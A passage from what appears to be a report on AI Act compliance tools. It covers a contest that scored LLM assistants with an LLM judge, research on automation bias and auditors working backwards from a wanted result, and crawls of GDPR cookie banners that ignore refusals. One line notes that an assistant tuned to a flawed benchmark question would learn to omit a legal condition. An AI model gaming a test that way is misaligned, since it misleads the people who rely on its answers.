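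### A contest for AI Act assistants

Many people ask a chatbot about the Act instead of using a classifier. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports the results of a contest, published in November, testing how well this works. The German company regenold contacted about 50 companies, universities and individuals, and five agreed to enter a purpose-built assistant. The organisers compared these assistants with three general-purpose systems, two of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

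The assistants answered 110 open-ended questions, which the contestants had not seen. Each question came with up to five points that a correct answer had to contain, and another language model, GPT-5.4, checked whether each point was there. A person reviewed 50 of these judgements and agreed with all of them, which suggests that GPT-5.4 checked for the points properly, but doesn't show that they were the right points to require.

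The assistants also took a harder version of the test, in which the question followed a long conversation about the Act. After the first answer, the user objected that it might contain hallucinations (made-up information), and the organisers scored the next answer. The table gives the share of questions for which the answer met every criterion.

| Assistant | Standard test | With a long conversation and an objection |
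|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with document retrieval | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% |
| Unnamed general-purpose system with search | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 61.8% |

The contest's overall score combines eight measures, including speed, brevity and the choice of legal references. Only two specialist products, Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI, beat all three general-purpose systems on that score. Their advantage disappears on correctness alone. GPT-5.5 with a basic retrieval system was less than one percentage point behind the leader in the standard test and came first in the harder one. The two specialist products mainly offered shorter answers and fewer irrelevant references, which has some value to a busy compliance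 officer.

The objection lowered scores less than one might have expected from the chatbot that reversed itself. Scores fell by a few points for most of the better assistants and rose for two of the weaker ones, perhaps because the objection led them to correct a poor first answer. But the objection was vague and proposed no alternative answer. A provider arguing for a lower tier would propose one, so the test gives little evidence of how the assistants would respond to that kind of pressure.

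#### Marks lost for a careful answer

The question the assistants failed most often was whether an AI system is high-risk if it structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III. This again involves the exception to an exception. The organisers wanted a clear "no", and their criteria explicitly count "not necessarily" as wrong. Across all the assistants and repeated judgements, 45 of 48 results were failures.

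"Not necessarily" is arguably the better answer. Deduplicating records is a typical narrow procedural task, so the derogation will often apply, but not if the system profiles people. The long conversation in the harder version of the test includes a statement to that effect. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that these failures may partly reflect the question-writer's preference for a decisive answer. An assistant tuned to do well on this question would learn to leave out the profiling condition, which the product manager's checker failed to apply.

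Another of the most-failed questions was about the Act's risk categories. An answer that mentioned "limited risk" lost marks unless it explained that the term is not a legal definition. The Greek benchmark from the same year accepts only four labels, and "limited" is one of them, so an answer that is correct there could lose marks in this test.

The contest's questions also follow the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the July amendment. One is about high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, a date the amendment replaced. An assistant could therefore lose marks for using up-to-date information. Most of the questions are about what the Act says rather than which tier a particular product belongs in, so a score of 90% doesn't mean an assistant would classify 90% of a company's systems correctly.

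The result on tone may matter most to users. The judge found the language professional and clear in about 99% of cases, including nearly all the answers from the assistant that met every criterion less than two-thirds of the time. Someone without legal training would have had little chance of telling good answers from bad ones by their wording.

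## Experiments on how professionals rely on decision aids

A wrong tier does harm when somebody acts on it, so how people treat a checker's result matters as well as how often it is wrong. Psychologists have studied reliance on decision aids in simulated cockpits since the 1990s. Accounting researchers have studied it in auditors, who are probably the closest match to compliance staff because they fill in their firm's forms and apply standards that leave room for judgement.

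None of the experiments below asked people to classify AI systems under the AI Act, so applying their results to a compliance department is an inference. Nearly all also predate chatbots. The participants used checklists, formulas and simple alerts, which resemble questionnaires and rule engines more than language models.

### Wrong instructions and missing warnings

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error in automation bias. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong output, as the product manager did. An *omission error* is missing something because the tool did not flag it, such as a registration duty that its report left out.

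*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, in which 80 undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator. The students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and some gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students were told that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right.

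Each student faced 100 events. The aid, for the students who had it, was right on 88 events, gave no instruction on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the average results.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed when the aid was silent (6 events) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
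| Wrong instructions followed (6 events) | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses overall (100 events) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid failed to announce six events. Students using it missed about two in five of these, while students without it hardly ever missed them. Students using the aid also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions, even though the gauge or map that contradicted these instructions was on the same screen. One student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

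In the 1999 paper, people with the aid did better over all 100 events than people without it. According to the abstract, the unaided group outperformed the aided group, but that is true only of the 12 events where the aid failed. Based on the averages in the table, the aided group handled about 47% of those failures correctly, and the unaided group about 99%. If people's behaviour stayed the same, the aid would be worth having until it failed on roughly one event in five, though people would presumably trust a worse aid less. A company can't make even this rough calculation for an AI Act checker, because nobody has measured how often checkers are wrong.

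The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Someone who knows that these tools make mistakes may therefore still not check the result. The students who most strongly agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility also made more errors of both kinds.

Most checkers come with a notice that the result is not legal advice. The students had a clearer warning and it didn't protect them, which is a reason to expect little from such notices. Compliance staff might do better or worse than the students. They have days to check a result, while the students had only the ten seconds that a gauge stayed in the red. But the students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge. A product manager has to read Article 6 and find out what the GDPR means by profiling.

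### Attention and workload

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this kind of experiment in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained the errors largely through attention. They found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. People then look less often at whatever the machine seems to be handling. On this account, someone can miss a problem the tool didn't flag without believing the tool is right, because they didn't check.

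Skitka's results fit this explanation only partly. If the aid had freed up attention, the students who had it should have followed the target better with the joystick. They didn't, and they found the experiment just as difficult as the students without it did.

Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it can make people misunderstand why these errors happen and choose the wrong remedy. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes. For example, a tool that highlights some items will steer where a reviewer looks, even if the reviewer intends to check everything. Telling that reviewer to trust the tool less might not help much.

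Suppose a privacy officer has a register of 200 AI systems, and a checker marks 15 of them as high-risk. The officer, who also has to handle data breaches and access requests, spends the month on those 15, and nobody reviews the other 185. Any system the checker wrongly cleared is among those 185. The laboratory results make it plausible that under-classification would go unnoticed in this way, but they don't show how often it would happen.

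In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

### Fraud checklists that lowered the alarm

Before auditing a company's accounts, auditors estimate the risk that its managers have falsified them. Many firms give their auditors a checklist of warning signs, or *red flags*, such as a weak board of directors or unusually heavy debt. The checklist is supposed to make sure nobody forgets one.

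Pincus tested such a questionnaire in 1989. According to Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, it made no significant difference when auditors assessed a company without fraud, but when they assessed a company with fraud, those with the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those without it. Hayes (2006), in *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision*, adds that the questionnaire made the auditors more thorough and consistent in gathering information, as its designers intended, even though their final judgement was worse.

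Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found much the same with 69 auditors and a real fraud case from the files of the US securities regulator. Auditors with a standard risk checklist gave lower risk ratings than auditors without one. Some of the auditors also received a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of procedures. These auditors designed less effective plans for finding the fraud, judged against a benchmark that an expert panel had validated. They were also no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. Users of the Siemens tool were similarly slow to contact an expert.

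Auditors who rated the risk higher wanted to consult specialists more. A checklist that lowers the rating could therefore also make an auditor less likely to call the specialist who would have spotted the mistake. Asare and Wright didn't test this sequence directly, but their results show each step separately.

#### Why a list might reassure people

Wood's own experiment tested one explanation, *dilution*, which means that irrelevant facts, such as which days a client gives its staff as paid holidays, weaken the effect of relevant ones. In the experiment, 140 senior auditors from Big 4 firms, with about three years' experience on average, assessed a fictional publisher of college textbooks. Some saw only facts relevant to fraud, while others also saw irrelevant ones. Half of the auditors had a red-flag checklist. The irrelevant facts lowered fraud ratings more among auditors with the checklist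 than among those without it, even when the case contained strong signs of fraud.

Wood proposes that auditors compare the client with a mental picture of a fraudulent company, and that a checklist encourages this by supplying the picture. They would then be reassured by anything that doesn't match, including facts that have nothing to do with fraud. The experiment's results fit this theory, but it measured the auditors' ratings rather than their reasoning.

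Dilution does not affect a rule engine, because one "yes" to an Annex III use counts in full however many times the user answers "no" elsewhere. But it could affect the people who decide on the answers and review the report. If 28 of 30 answers correctly rule out toys, medical devices, border control and so on, the product may seem so harmless that a reviewer passes over a doubtful answer about profiling. None of the experiments here tested this, though a vendor easily could by giving reviewers the same doubtful answer in a short report and in a long one.

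Some fraud aids have done better than checklists. Hayes cites a 1997 experiment by Eining and colleagues in which auditors who relied on a decision aid were better at distinguishing between levels of fraud risk. Checklists are therefore a poor basis for conclusions about decision aids in general. A plain checklist leaves the auditor to weigh the facts, which may be the task people need help with.

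### Working backwards from the wanted result

When auditors check an account, they usually examine a sample of the items in it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes a formula for the size of the sample:

sample size = (book value of the account ÷ tolerable misstatement) × assurance factor

The tolerable misstatement is the largest error the auditor could accept in the account. The assurance factor comes from a table and ranges from 1 to 3. It depends on two judgements: how likely the client's controls are to have let errors through, and how far the auditor is relying on other checks.

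Say the account's value is 20 times the tolerable misstatement, and the auditor rates control risk as "slightly below maximum". If reliance on other checks is "moderate", the factor is 2.0 and the sample is 40 items. If it is "substantial", the factor is 1.6 and the sample is 32. An auditor who thinks 40 is too many can get 32 by changing "moderate" to "substantial".

Kachelmeier and Messier found signs of this in 1990, in an experiment described in *Factors Influencing Working Backwards Among Auditors* (Farewell, 2001). One group of auditors read a case and used an earlier version of the formula. Another group made the same judgements without knowing how the formula would combine them, and the researchers calculated the sample sizes. The second group's samples were significantly larger. Auditors who could see the result had probably adjusted their inputs until it looked right to them, which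 is called *working backwards*.

Messier, Kachelmeier and Jensen ran a similar experiment with 149 experienced auditors after the AICPA had revised its guidance. They report in *An Experimental Assessment of Recent Professional Developments in Nonstatistical Audit Sampling Guidance* (2001) that auditors still worked backwards. Giving some of them an extra worksheet for calculating tolerable misstatement made sample sizes less varied and slightly larger, but did not stop the practice.

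Both experiments showed working backwards only indirectly, through a difference between groups. Farewell observed it directly, using software that recorded each step as auditors from Grant Thornton worked through the case. About 30% of them went back and changed their inputs to alter the sample size. It made no difference whether they were using their own firm's formula, which they knew, or the AICPA's. The true share could be higher, because the software could not detect calculations done mentally, or lower, if some auditors had honestly changed their minds about the client.

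An auditor who has tested more of a client's controls should need a smaller sample, but Farewell found that this relationship disappeared after the auditors changed their inputs. The final inputs described the client poorly, though each would have looked reasonable in the file.

Strict rules about the output may encourage auditors to change the inputs. Grant Thornton required a written justification from any auditor who departed from the formula's result by ten items or more. An auditor who quietly changed an input could get a different result without departing from the formula.

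Farewell notes a similar effect in tax work. When researchers replaced a vague legal threshold with a strict numerical one, tax practitioners reported just as aggressively as before. They had used the old threshold's vagueness to justify their decisions, and under the new one they interpreted the evidence more generously instead. *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards* (Hackenbrack and Nelson, 1996) describes an experiment in which experienced auditors had an incentive to allow a client's aggressive accounting method and justified doing so through their reading of the standards.

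This finding applies most directly to classification. Gasiola and colleagues inferred from incentives that firms would engage in risk hacking, and these experiments show professionals doing something very similar. A provider also has more to gain than an auditor, because the provider can shed most of the Act's duties while the auditor saves a few items. Banks that calculate their own risk have a comparable incentive. The tax result suggests that more precise rules may not solve the problem. If the Commission defined "narrow procedural task" in detail, some providers would probably start describing their products differently.

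Applying the 30% figure to providers as well would be a mistake. The auditors may have sincerely thought that the formula required too much work, and sometimes they may have been right. Providers have more to gain, so their share could easily be higher, although the threat of penalties might discourage some.

### Losing the knowledge to object

Users need to know enough law to notice when a checker is wrong. Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, studied whether years of using supportive software affect that kind of knowledge. They asked auditors from three international firms to list the main business risks in an industry they knew well, without using their firm's software. As Dowling and colleagues had predicted, auditors whose software normally gave them little support listed more of the relevant risks than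 those whose software gave them more.

*Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar comparison of two firms by Stuart and Prawitt in 2012. Auditors from both firms did equally well on two simple tasks, but those from the firm with the more formalised process did significantly worse on two complex tasks.

Neither study could assign auditors to firms at random. The firms surely differed in whom they hired and how they trained them, and two or three firms are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the software. Dowling and colleagues call their study exploratory.

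The evidence from beginners is somewhat better. Arnold and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by McCall and colleagues, in which novices learned a task either with a knowledge management system or from manual materials. Those with the system did better while they had it and significantly worse once the researchers took it away. Hayes describes a 1997 experiment by Glover and colleagues in which students calculated a taxpayer's liability. Students with a computerised aid learned less about the task and relied on the aid too much, despite its limited accuracy.

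Arnold and colleagues use the word *deskilling* both for experts who forget what they no longer practise and for beginners who never learn it. The second meaning fits AI Act compliance better, because hardly anyone has long experience of using the high-risk rules, which don't apply yet. A company that has a checker classify its systems from the start may have nobody on its staff who has ever worked through Article 6 unaided. That does no harm until the checker's rules go out of date or an unusual product comes along, when nobody will be able to challenge the result. A checker may still be an improvement for a small firm that would otherwise know nothing about the Act. The auditing studies don't show whether this is so, because they compared more and less supportive software, and the users were already professionals.

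### When people ignore good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. Hayes reviews many experiments on this. In a 1986 study by Arkes and colleagues, confidence in their own ability made people rely less on a simple decision rule. In the same year, Peterson and Pitz had students predict how many games a baseball team would win. Students who saw a statistical model's prediction became more accurate, but they would have done even better by copying it.

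In Hayes's own experiment, 132 senior auditors assessed the risk of management fraud with a decision aid they could use or ignore. Their opinion of the aid's usefulness best explained whether they relied on it, and mattered more than their confidence in themselves.

When classifying an AI system, an experienced product lawyer might dismiss the checker's correct "high-risk" result because the product feels harmless. A general instruction to distrust the checker would make this mistake more likely. A company needs staff who know enough about the checker's weaknesses to trust it on a spam filter and doubt it on a CV-ranking tool.

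Users who work backwards, changing their answers to get the result they want, are also ignoring advice, and this is harder to detect than open disagreement. A lawyer who disagrees with the result in writing gives reasons that a colleague or an authority can challenge, but when a user changes an answer instead, the file shows a result that appears to match the company's view.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

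Skitka ran a second flight simulation, with 144 students, to see what would reduce automation bias. Some students worked alone and some in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" next to each of the aid's instructions. Each student also received one of three kinds of training, and only the training affected automation bias.

| Training | Average number of wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
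| You can check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid against the instruments | 3.31 |
| People tend to rely on such aids too much, in these two ways; you must check | 2.59 |

Explaining the two errors to students cut the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, but they still followed more than two in six. None of the measures, including the training, reduced the number of events that students missed because the aid did not flag them.

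This makes training about automation bias worth trying in a compliance department, and suggests that a "please verify this result" banner is almost useless. The result for pairs also casts some doubt on the common practice of having a second person sign off a classification. But the second student in each pair was busy with multiplication problems and watched the same screen, including the aid. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if two people filled in the questionnaire separately and then compared answers.

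#### Accountability and justification

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether pilots using airline-type cockpit automation make fewer errors when they have to account for their performance. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but careful people may be more inclined to feel that way. Naming a "responsible person" on a form might therefore achieve less than companies hope.

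In the same experiment, pilots who explained their decisions afterwards tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. If a provider's staff wait months to record their reasons for using the Article 6(3) derogation, they may sincerely describe checks that nobody made.

Having to justify a decision has worked better in at least one case. According to Hayes, Ashton found in 1992 that auditors who had to justify their predictions of bond ratings became more accurate and more consistent. The difference may lie in the task, since a bond rating prediction has a right answer and the auditors had no stake in it. People who do have a stake may use the justification to defend the answer they wanted, as Hackenbrack and Nelson's auditors did.

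#### Explanations and better questions

Arnold and colleagues tried to design software that teaches its users. Over three days, 67 novice accountants worked through six simulated client engagements with one of four versions of a system. The screens had either a generic layout or one that grouped information the way experts do. Explanations appeared either automatically, at a level suited to the user's experience, or only on request. The expert layout and the automatic explanations each brought the novices' understanding of the subject closer to that of experts.

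That result is encouraging, but the study measured how the novices organised their knowledge, not whether they would catch the system's mistakes. Hayes also cites a 1991 study by Eining and Dorr in which explanations had no effect on learning. The easiest feature for a checker to copy would be the automatic delivery, with each definition in the question itself instead of behind a link.

Another approach is to have people connect the facts before they judge them. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, a 2008 dissertation, auditors who were prompted to link a client's red flags to what its managers were trying to achieve identified more of the relevant fraud risks. A checker could similarly start by having the user describe what happens to an applicant with a low score. Someone who has just written "the recruiter probably won't open their CV" will find it harder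 to claim that the ranking is only preparatory.

#### Deciding before seeing the result

People often suggest that users should form their own view before they look at a tool's answer, which would at least give them something to compare it with. But in the sampling experiments, auditors seem to have worked backwards because they already had a number in mind. A product manager who first writes down "minimal risk" may likewise answer the tool's questions to match.

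The auditors in Kachelmeier and Messier's second group made their judgements without seeing what those judgements would lead to. This was not set up as a remedy, but it suggests a safer order for a checker, which could collect and lock the factual answers before it shows any tier, then ask for a reason each time somebody changes one. The checker should still publish its rules so that lawyers can find mistakes in them. A determined user could work backwards from the published rules, but the log would show the first answer, the later answer and the reason given for the change, so a reviewer would know which answers to question first.

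## Measurements and interviews on GDPR compliance tools

Most of the experiments on auditors and students used prepared cases and lasted a few hours at most. Privacy software offers evidence from years of ordinary use. Companies have bought a lot of it since the GDPR took effect in 2018, and outsiders can check some of its results by visiting a website, refusing tracking and seeing whether the tracking stops.

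Much of this research is about *consent management platforms*, software that shows a website's cookie banner and records the visitor's choice. Cookies are small files that a site or its partners store in the visitor's browser, and many let advertisers follow a person from one site to another. EU law requires consent before a site stores any cookie it doesn't strictly need. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, used web archives to follow 11,364 websites in 30 European countries. The share of sites using one of these platforms rose from about 12% in 2018 to 40% in 2024.

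### How a refusal gets lost

When a visitor clicks "reject all", the platform saves the choice as a short code called the *consent string*. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) describes an American format with only four characters. In the string "1YYN", the 1 is the version of the format, the first Y means the site told the visitor about the right to opt out, and the second Y means the visitor opted out. The N means the site had not joined a particular industry agreement.

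The consent string correctly records a refusal, but it doesn't block anything. The advertising scripts on the page, which usually belong to other companies, have to look it up and act on it. *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026) describes this as a fundamental design flaw of online advertising. Sites contact advertisers as usual, attach the refusal to the message, and rely on the advertisers to discard data they have already received.

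Platforms can also block scripts and cookies until the visitor agrees, but this works only if someone has put each one in the right category. If the site's owner lists an advertising cookie as "necessary", the platform will let it through even when the visitor refuses. The category is a flag that someone fills in, much like "profiles people" in an AI Act checker.

Few owners could check how all their partners handle a refusal of consent. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) cites a study of the five largest platforms, in which a median of 315 companies sought consent through a single click.

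*Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) points out that the main European format for consent strings comes from IAB Europe, which represents the online advertising industry. Belgium's data protection authority challenged IAB Europe's framework, partly because it let companies track people on the basis of the companies' own "legitimate interest" instead of consent. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a consent string can itself be personal data, and that IAB Europe can share legal responsibility for how its members handle these strings. An organisation can therefore have legal duties even if it only writes the standard for a compliance tool.

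### Consent records compared with cookies

In 2020 Matte, Bielova and Santos tested European sites that used the IAB framework. About 10% of the sites recorded consent before the visitor had made a choice, and about 5% recorded consent after a refusal.

Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues ran similar tests on 9,132 sites with the framework, 2,548 of which had a reject button (*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, 2024). They checked which cookies the sites set rather than the stored record.

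| | Sites that recorded consent (Matte, Bielova and Santos) | Sites that set analytics or advertising cookies (Bouhoula and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any choice | 10% | 85.6% |
| After a refusal | 5% | 81.9% |

The studies took place several years apart and covered different sites. Bouhoula and colleagues also suggest that some platforms had dropped the framework because of the legal uncertainty, leaving those more willing to take risks. But they think the difference in method could explain the gap. That seems right, since a site can record a refusal correctly and still set advertising cookies.

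*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 British websites that used one of five major consent platforms. About a third treated visitors as having consented before they had done anything. Bouhoula and colleagues later examined 12,300 sites that used the same platforms and found that 72% set analytics or advertising cookies before visitors made any choice. They attribute the difference partly to the older study's smaller sample and partly to its method.

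#### The 97,000-site crawl

For their main study, Bouhoula and colleagues examined 97,090 websites popular in 15 European countries in March 2023. A *crawler*, a program that visits pages automatically, opened each site, looked for a cookie notice, and tried the available buttons. One language model identified what each button did, and another identified the purposes declared in the notice. A third model sorted the cookies by purpose. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a site as tracking only if at least two of its cookies appeared to serve analytics or advertising.

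The crawler loaded 85,443 sites in a language it could handle, and 72.2% of those had at least one potential violation.

| Potential violation | Sites tested | Share with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics or advertising cookies but no notice | 64,828 | 32.0% |
| An accept button but no reject button | 33,431 | 56.7% |
| Such cookies before any choice | 48,843 | 73.4% |
| Such cookies after a refusal | 16,231 | 65.4% |
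| Such cookies with no matching purpose in the initial notice | 48,843 | 26.1% |

The researchers checked the method by hand on 500 sites. When the crawler reported that a site had ignored a refusal, it was right about nine times in ten, but it missed more than a third of the ignored refusals. The 65.4% is therefore probably too low.

Among sites ranked in the top thousand in their country, 55% of those with an accept button had no reject button, compared with 64% of sites near rank 500,000. But the top sites ignored refusals more often (70% against 57%), so judging the two groups by their banners would give the wrong answer about which was more likely to respect a refusal.

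#### Crawls published in 2026

Newer results show that refusing has some effect. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026), sites with a cookie notice made an average of 43.4 requests to trackers before visitors made a choice, 218.5 after they accepted, and 44.5 after they refused. Refusing avoids a fivefold increase, but it doesn't undo the tracking that the site began without asking.

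The same crawl completed a refusal on 602 sites, and 62% of them made more tracker requests afterwards than before. The average hardly changed, so most of the increases were presumably small or balanced by decreases on other sites. A request to a tracker also doesn't prove a violation, because the request may include the refusal.

*The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026) found long-lasting third-party cookies, which could be used for tracking, on more than 40% of sites before the visitor clicked anything. Refusing consent made no major difference.

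Aziz and Wilson ran the most thorough test of whether a visitor's opt-out reaches advertisers. Between August and November 2025 they crawled 7,896 popular sites from California, whose privacy law lets companies sell personal data until the person opts out. They tried a browser setting that sends every site an opt-out signal, which has legal force in California. They also used the platforms' own menus, and finally placed correct opt-out strings on the pages.

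This last test ruled out mistakes by site owners, because every page had an accurate record. Opting out still only slightly reduced the advertising material that pages loaded, whichever method the researchers used. Across the study, 82.7% of advertisers never received a consent string. California's law allows sites to keep sharing data with their service providers, so Aziz and Wilson counted only companies that sell advertising space. The result concerns a different law from the GDPR, but the formats and many of the companies are the same as in Europe.

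### Whether the platforms improved compliance

A consent platform could still be better than nothing. Dimova and colleagues have the best evidence on this, though they measured only whether a banner offers a way to refuse, not whether the site respects the refusal. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the study, the share with both an accept and a reject option rose from 2.9% in 2018 to 30.7% in 2024.

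| Type of banner in 2024 | Share with a reject option |
|---|---|
| Cookiebot | 55.2% |
| OneTrust | 49.2% |
| The site's own banner | 26.7% |
| Cookies Consent | 13.4% |

The large commercial platforms Cookiebot and OneTrust did about twice as well as banners that sites built themselves, while Cookies Consent, a free open-source platform, did about half as well. A firm that picked a platform at random could easily have done worse than if it had built its own banner.

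Dimova and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the platforms contributed little. Sites with their own banners improved at about the same times as sites using a platform, mostly after regulators acted. No major platform moved all its customers to a banner with a reject option, though it could have done so by withdrawing its other designs. The researchers also looked for signs that platforms had steered new customers towards better settings, but found none.

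This is convincing evidence that the platforms did not force their customers to comply, but weaker evidence that they had no influence. Cookiebot's biggest improvement came between June 2020 and December 2021, before the general rise in 2022, so something specific to Cookiebot or its customers may have helped. Many sites also changed platform. Cookies Consent's share of the platform market fell from 53% in 2018 to 6% in 2024, and an owner who replaced it with Cookiebot may simply have accepted a better default. But owners who pay for a platform may care more about compliance in the first place, and the data can't separate these explanations.

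Whether websites using OneTrust's consent software comply with the GDPR depends heavily on the settings their owners choose. In May 2021 noyb, a privacy campaign group, complained about 500 websites that used the software. By August, 42% of them had fixed the problems. The share of all OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. The owners could have chosen the better settings before anyone complained, but they had a reason to leave out the opt-out button. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* cites a finding that removing it from a banner's first screen raises the consent rate by about 23%.

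Regulators seem to have made more difference than software. Reject options were more common in countries where the national authority had published guidance (a correlation of 0.62) and where it had brought more cases (0.42). Correlations between countries can have many causes, however, and reject options reached 43% in Slovakia, which had no recorded cases or guidance. In France, the authority's recommendation of January 2020 had no visible effect, but reject options spread quickly after the authority fined Google and Facebook at the end of 2021.

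This suggests that the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act may have little effect until an authority acts on them. But the French experience is only one case, and the correlation for guidance was the stronger of the two.

### Forms that produce legal statements

Other privacy tools turn a developer's answers into a public statement, which is only as accurate as those answers. A policy generator assembles a privacy policy from ready-made clauses, based on what data the developer says the product collects. App stores have developers answer questions about their app's data, then display the answers as a privacy label.

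In the last row of their results, Bouhoula and colleagues compare a public statement of this kind with what the product does. About a quarter of sites with a cookie notice used analytics or advertising cookies without mentioning such a purpose in the notice's initial text. The share fell to 20.5% when the crawler also read the settings pages, because some sites stated the purpose only there.

False answers can come from a form's instructions as well as from misunderstanding. The GDPR requires companies to assess the risks to people before starting certain kinds of data processing, and many use a form to do this. Ari Waldman, a law professor and sociologist who has interviewed many people in the privacy business, described one company's form in an interview with the blog TeachPrivacy. The company's privacy professionals and lawyers had written instructions for engineers to "just check 'no'"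 in every box. They said they had to make things easy for engineers who didn't understand privacy.

Better questions would not have helped those engineers, because the company had already given them the answers. A check for contradictions, which the public AI Act checkers lack, would not have caught them either, because a form with only "no" answers is consistent. A reviewer might notice the pattern if the software showed how many of a company's forms contain only "no" answers.

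In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman cites a survey in which more than half of Americans believed that a company with a privacy policy does not share customers' information. Such a policy may describe in detail how the company does share it. The mere existence of a statement can therefore give many readers false assurance, even if everything in the statement is true.

### What people in the industry told Waldman

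For that article, Waldman went to privacy industry conferences between 2017 and 2019, interviewed people there, surveyed technology companies and their vendors, sat through product demonstrations and read trade journals. The article also uses interviews from an earlier 20-month project.

Waldman asked 13 compliance professionals about their record-keeping. Eleven agreed with a New York executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us." A deputy general counsel said that many of the privacy risk programmes he had seen dealt with risks to the organisation, such as fines and lawsuits, whereas the GDPR addresses risks to the people whose data the organisation holds. An engineer who had worked at Google recalled a manager saying that privacy had "checked the boxes", so the team could go ahead.

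The interviews are good evidence that this attitude exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is. Thirteen people is a small group, and agreeing with someone else's statement is easier than volunteering the same thought. People can also keep records to defend themselves and still obey the law, and the GDPR requires records of data processing. Waldman acknowledges this requirement and says repeatedly that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers.

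Waldman's later book, *Industry Unbound*, draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and observation. According to a review in Jotwell, it describes how technology companies limit the influence of employees who care about privacy and redirect their work towards the companies' own goals. This evidence is broader than the 13 interviews, but it still consists mostly of what people said about their work, and it does not measure how much data the companies would have collected otherwise.

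#### Vendors and their readings of the law

Waldman also looked at the companies that sell privacy software. An industry association listed 51 of them in 2017 and 192 in a later report. Waldman reports in the ProMarket article *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection* that almost 72% of vendors at some point presented their products as achieving GDPR compliance in general. Most of the products covered no more than two or three of the law's many requirements. One vendor with 13 employees, none of them a lawyer, claimed that its technology made it easy to comply with "any data-related legislation".

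The article doesn't report how many vendors the 72% is based on, and the market has changed a lot since then. AI Act checkers still show a similar mismatch between what they claim and what they cover, since they handle classification far better than the duties that follow from it.

Waldman's deeper objection, which Citron also raised about welfare software, is that engineers put their own interpretation of the law into code. Hiring good lawyers would not fully solve this, because the authorities themselves can disagree. The French authority penalised Google for having no reject button next to the accept button. Dimova and colleagues read the Italian authority's guidance as discouraging sites from giving refusal an equal place on the first screen. A platform with one default design for both countries follows one authority's position over the other's, and most of its customers will never know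 that the two disagree.

#### How symbols can become evidence

Waldman's explanation for this comes from Lauren Edelman, who studied American employment discrimination law. She found that vague laws leave employers' staff to work out what compliance means. The staff tend to choose measures that fit the way the company already runs, such as written policies, training sessions and internal complaint procedures. Some of these measures help employees, but others have little effect in practice.

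In Edelman's account, courts then begin to accept the measures as evidence. At first judges only mention that a company has a complaint procedure. Later they treat the procedure as relevant to whether the company discriminated, and eventually its existence can settle the question, even though the Civil Rights Act doesn't require one. Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

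Waldman sees the same process beginning in privacy law and gives Google as an example. A 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, required Google to have an outside assessor review its privacy programme every two years. The first report concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, citing Google's own answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. Waldman had only a redacted version, so some of the conclusions may have had more evidence behind them. But an assessor who relies on the company's statements can't find out whether they are true.

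The last stage of the theory, in which courts accept a symbol of compliance as proof of compliance, is the least certain for privacy. Waldman wrote in 2020 that this stage was still difficult to assess because the major privacy laws were so new. No court has had to decide how much weight to give a PDF from an AI Act checker.

#### The case for the paperwork

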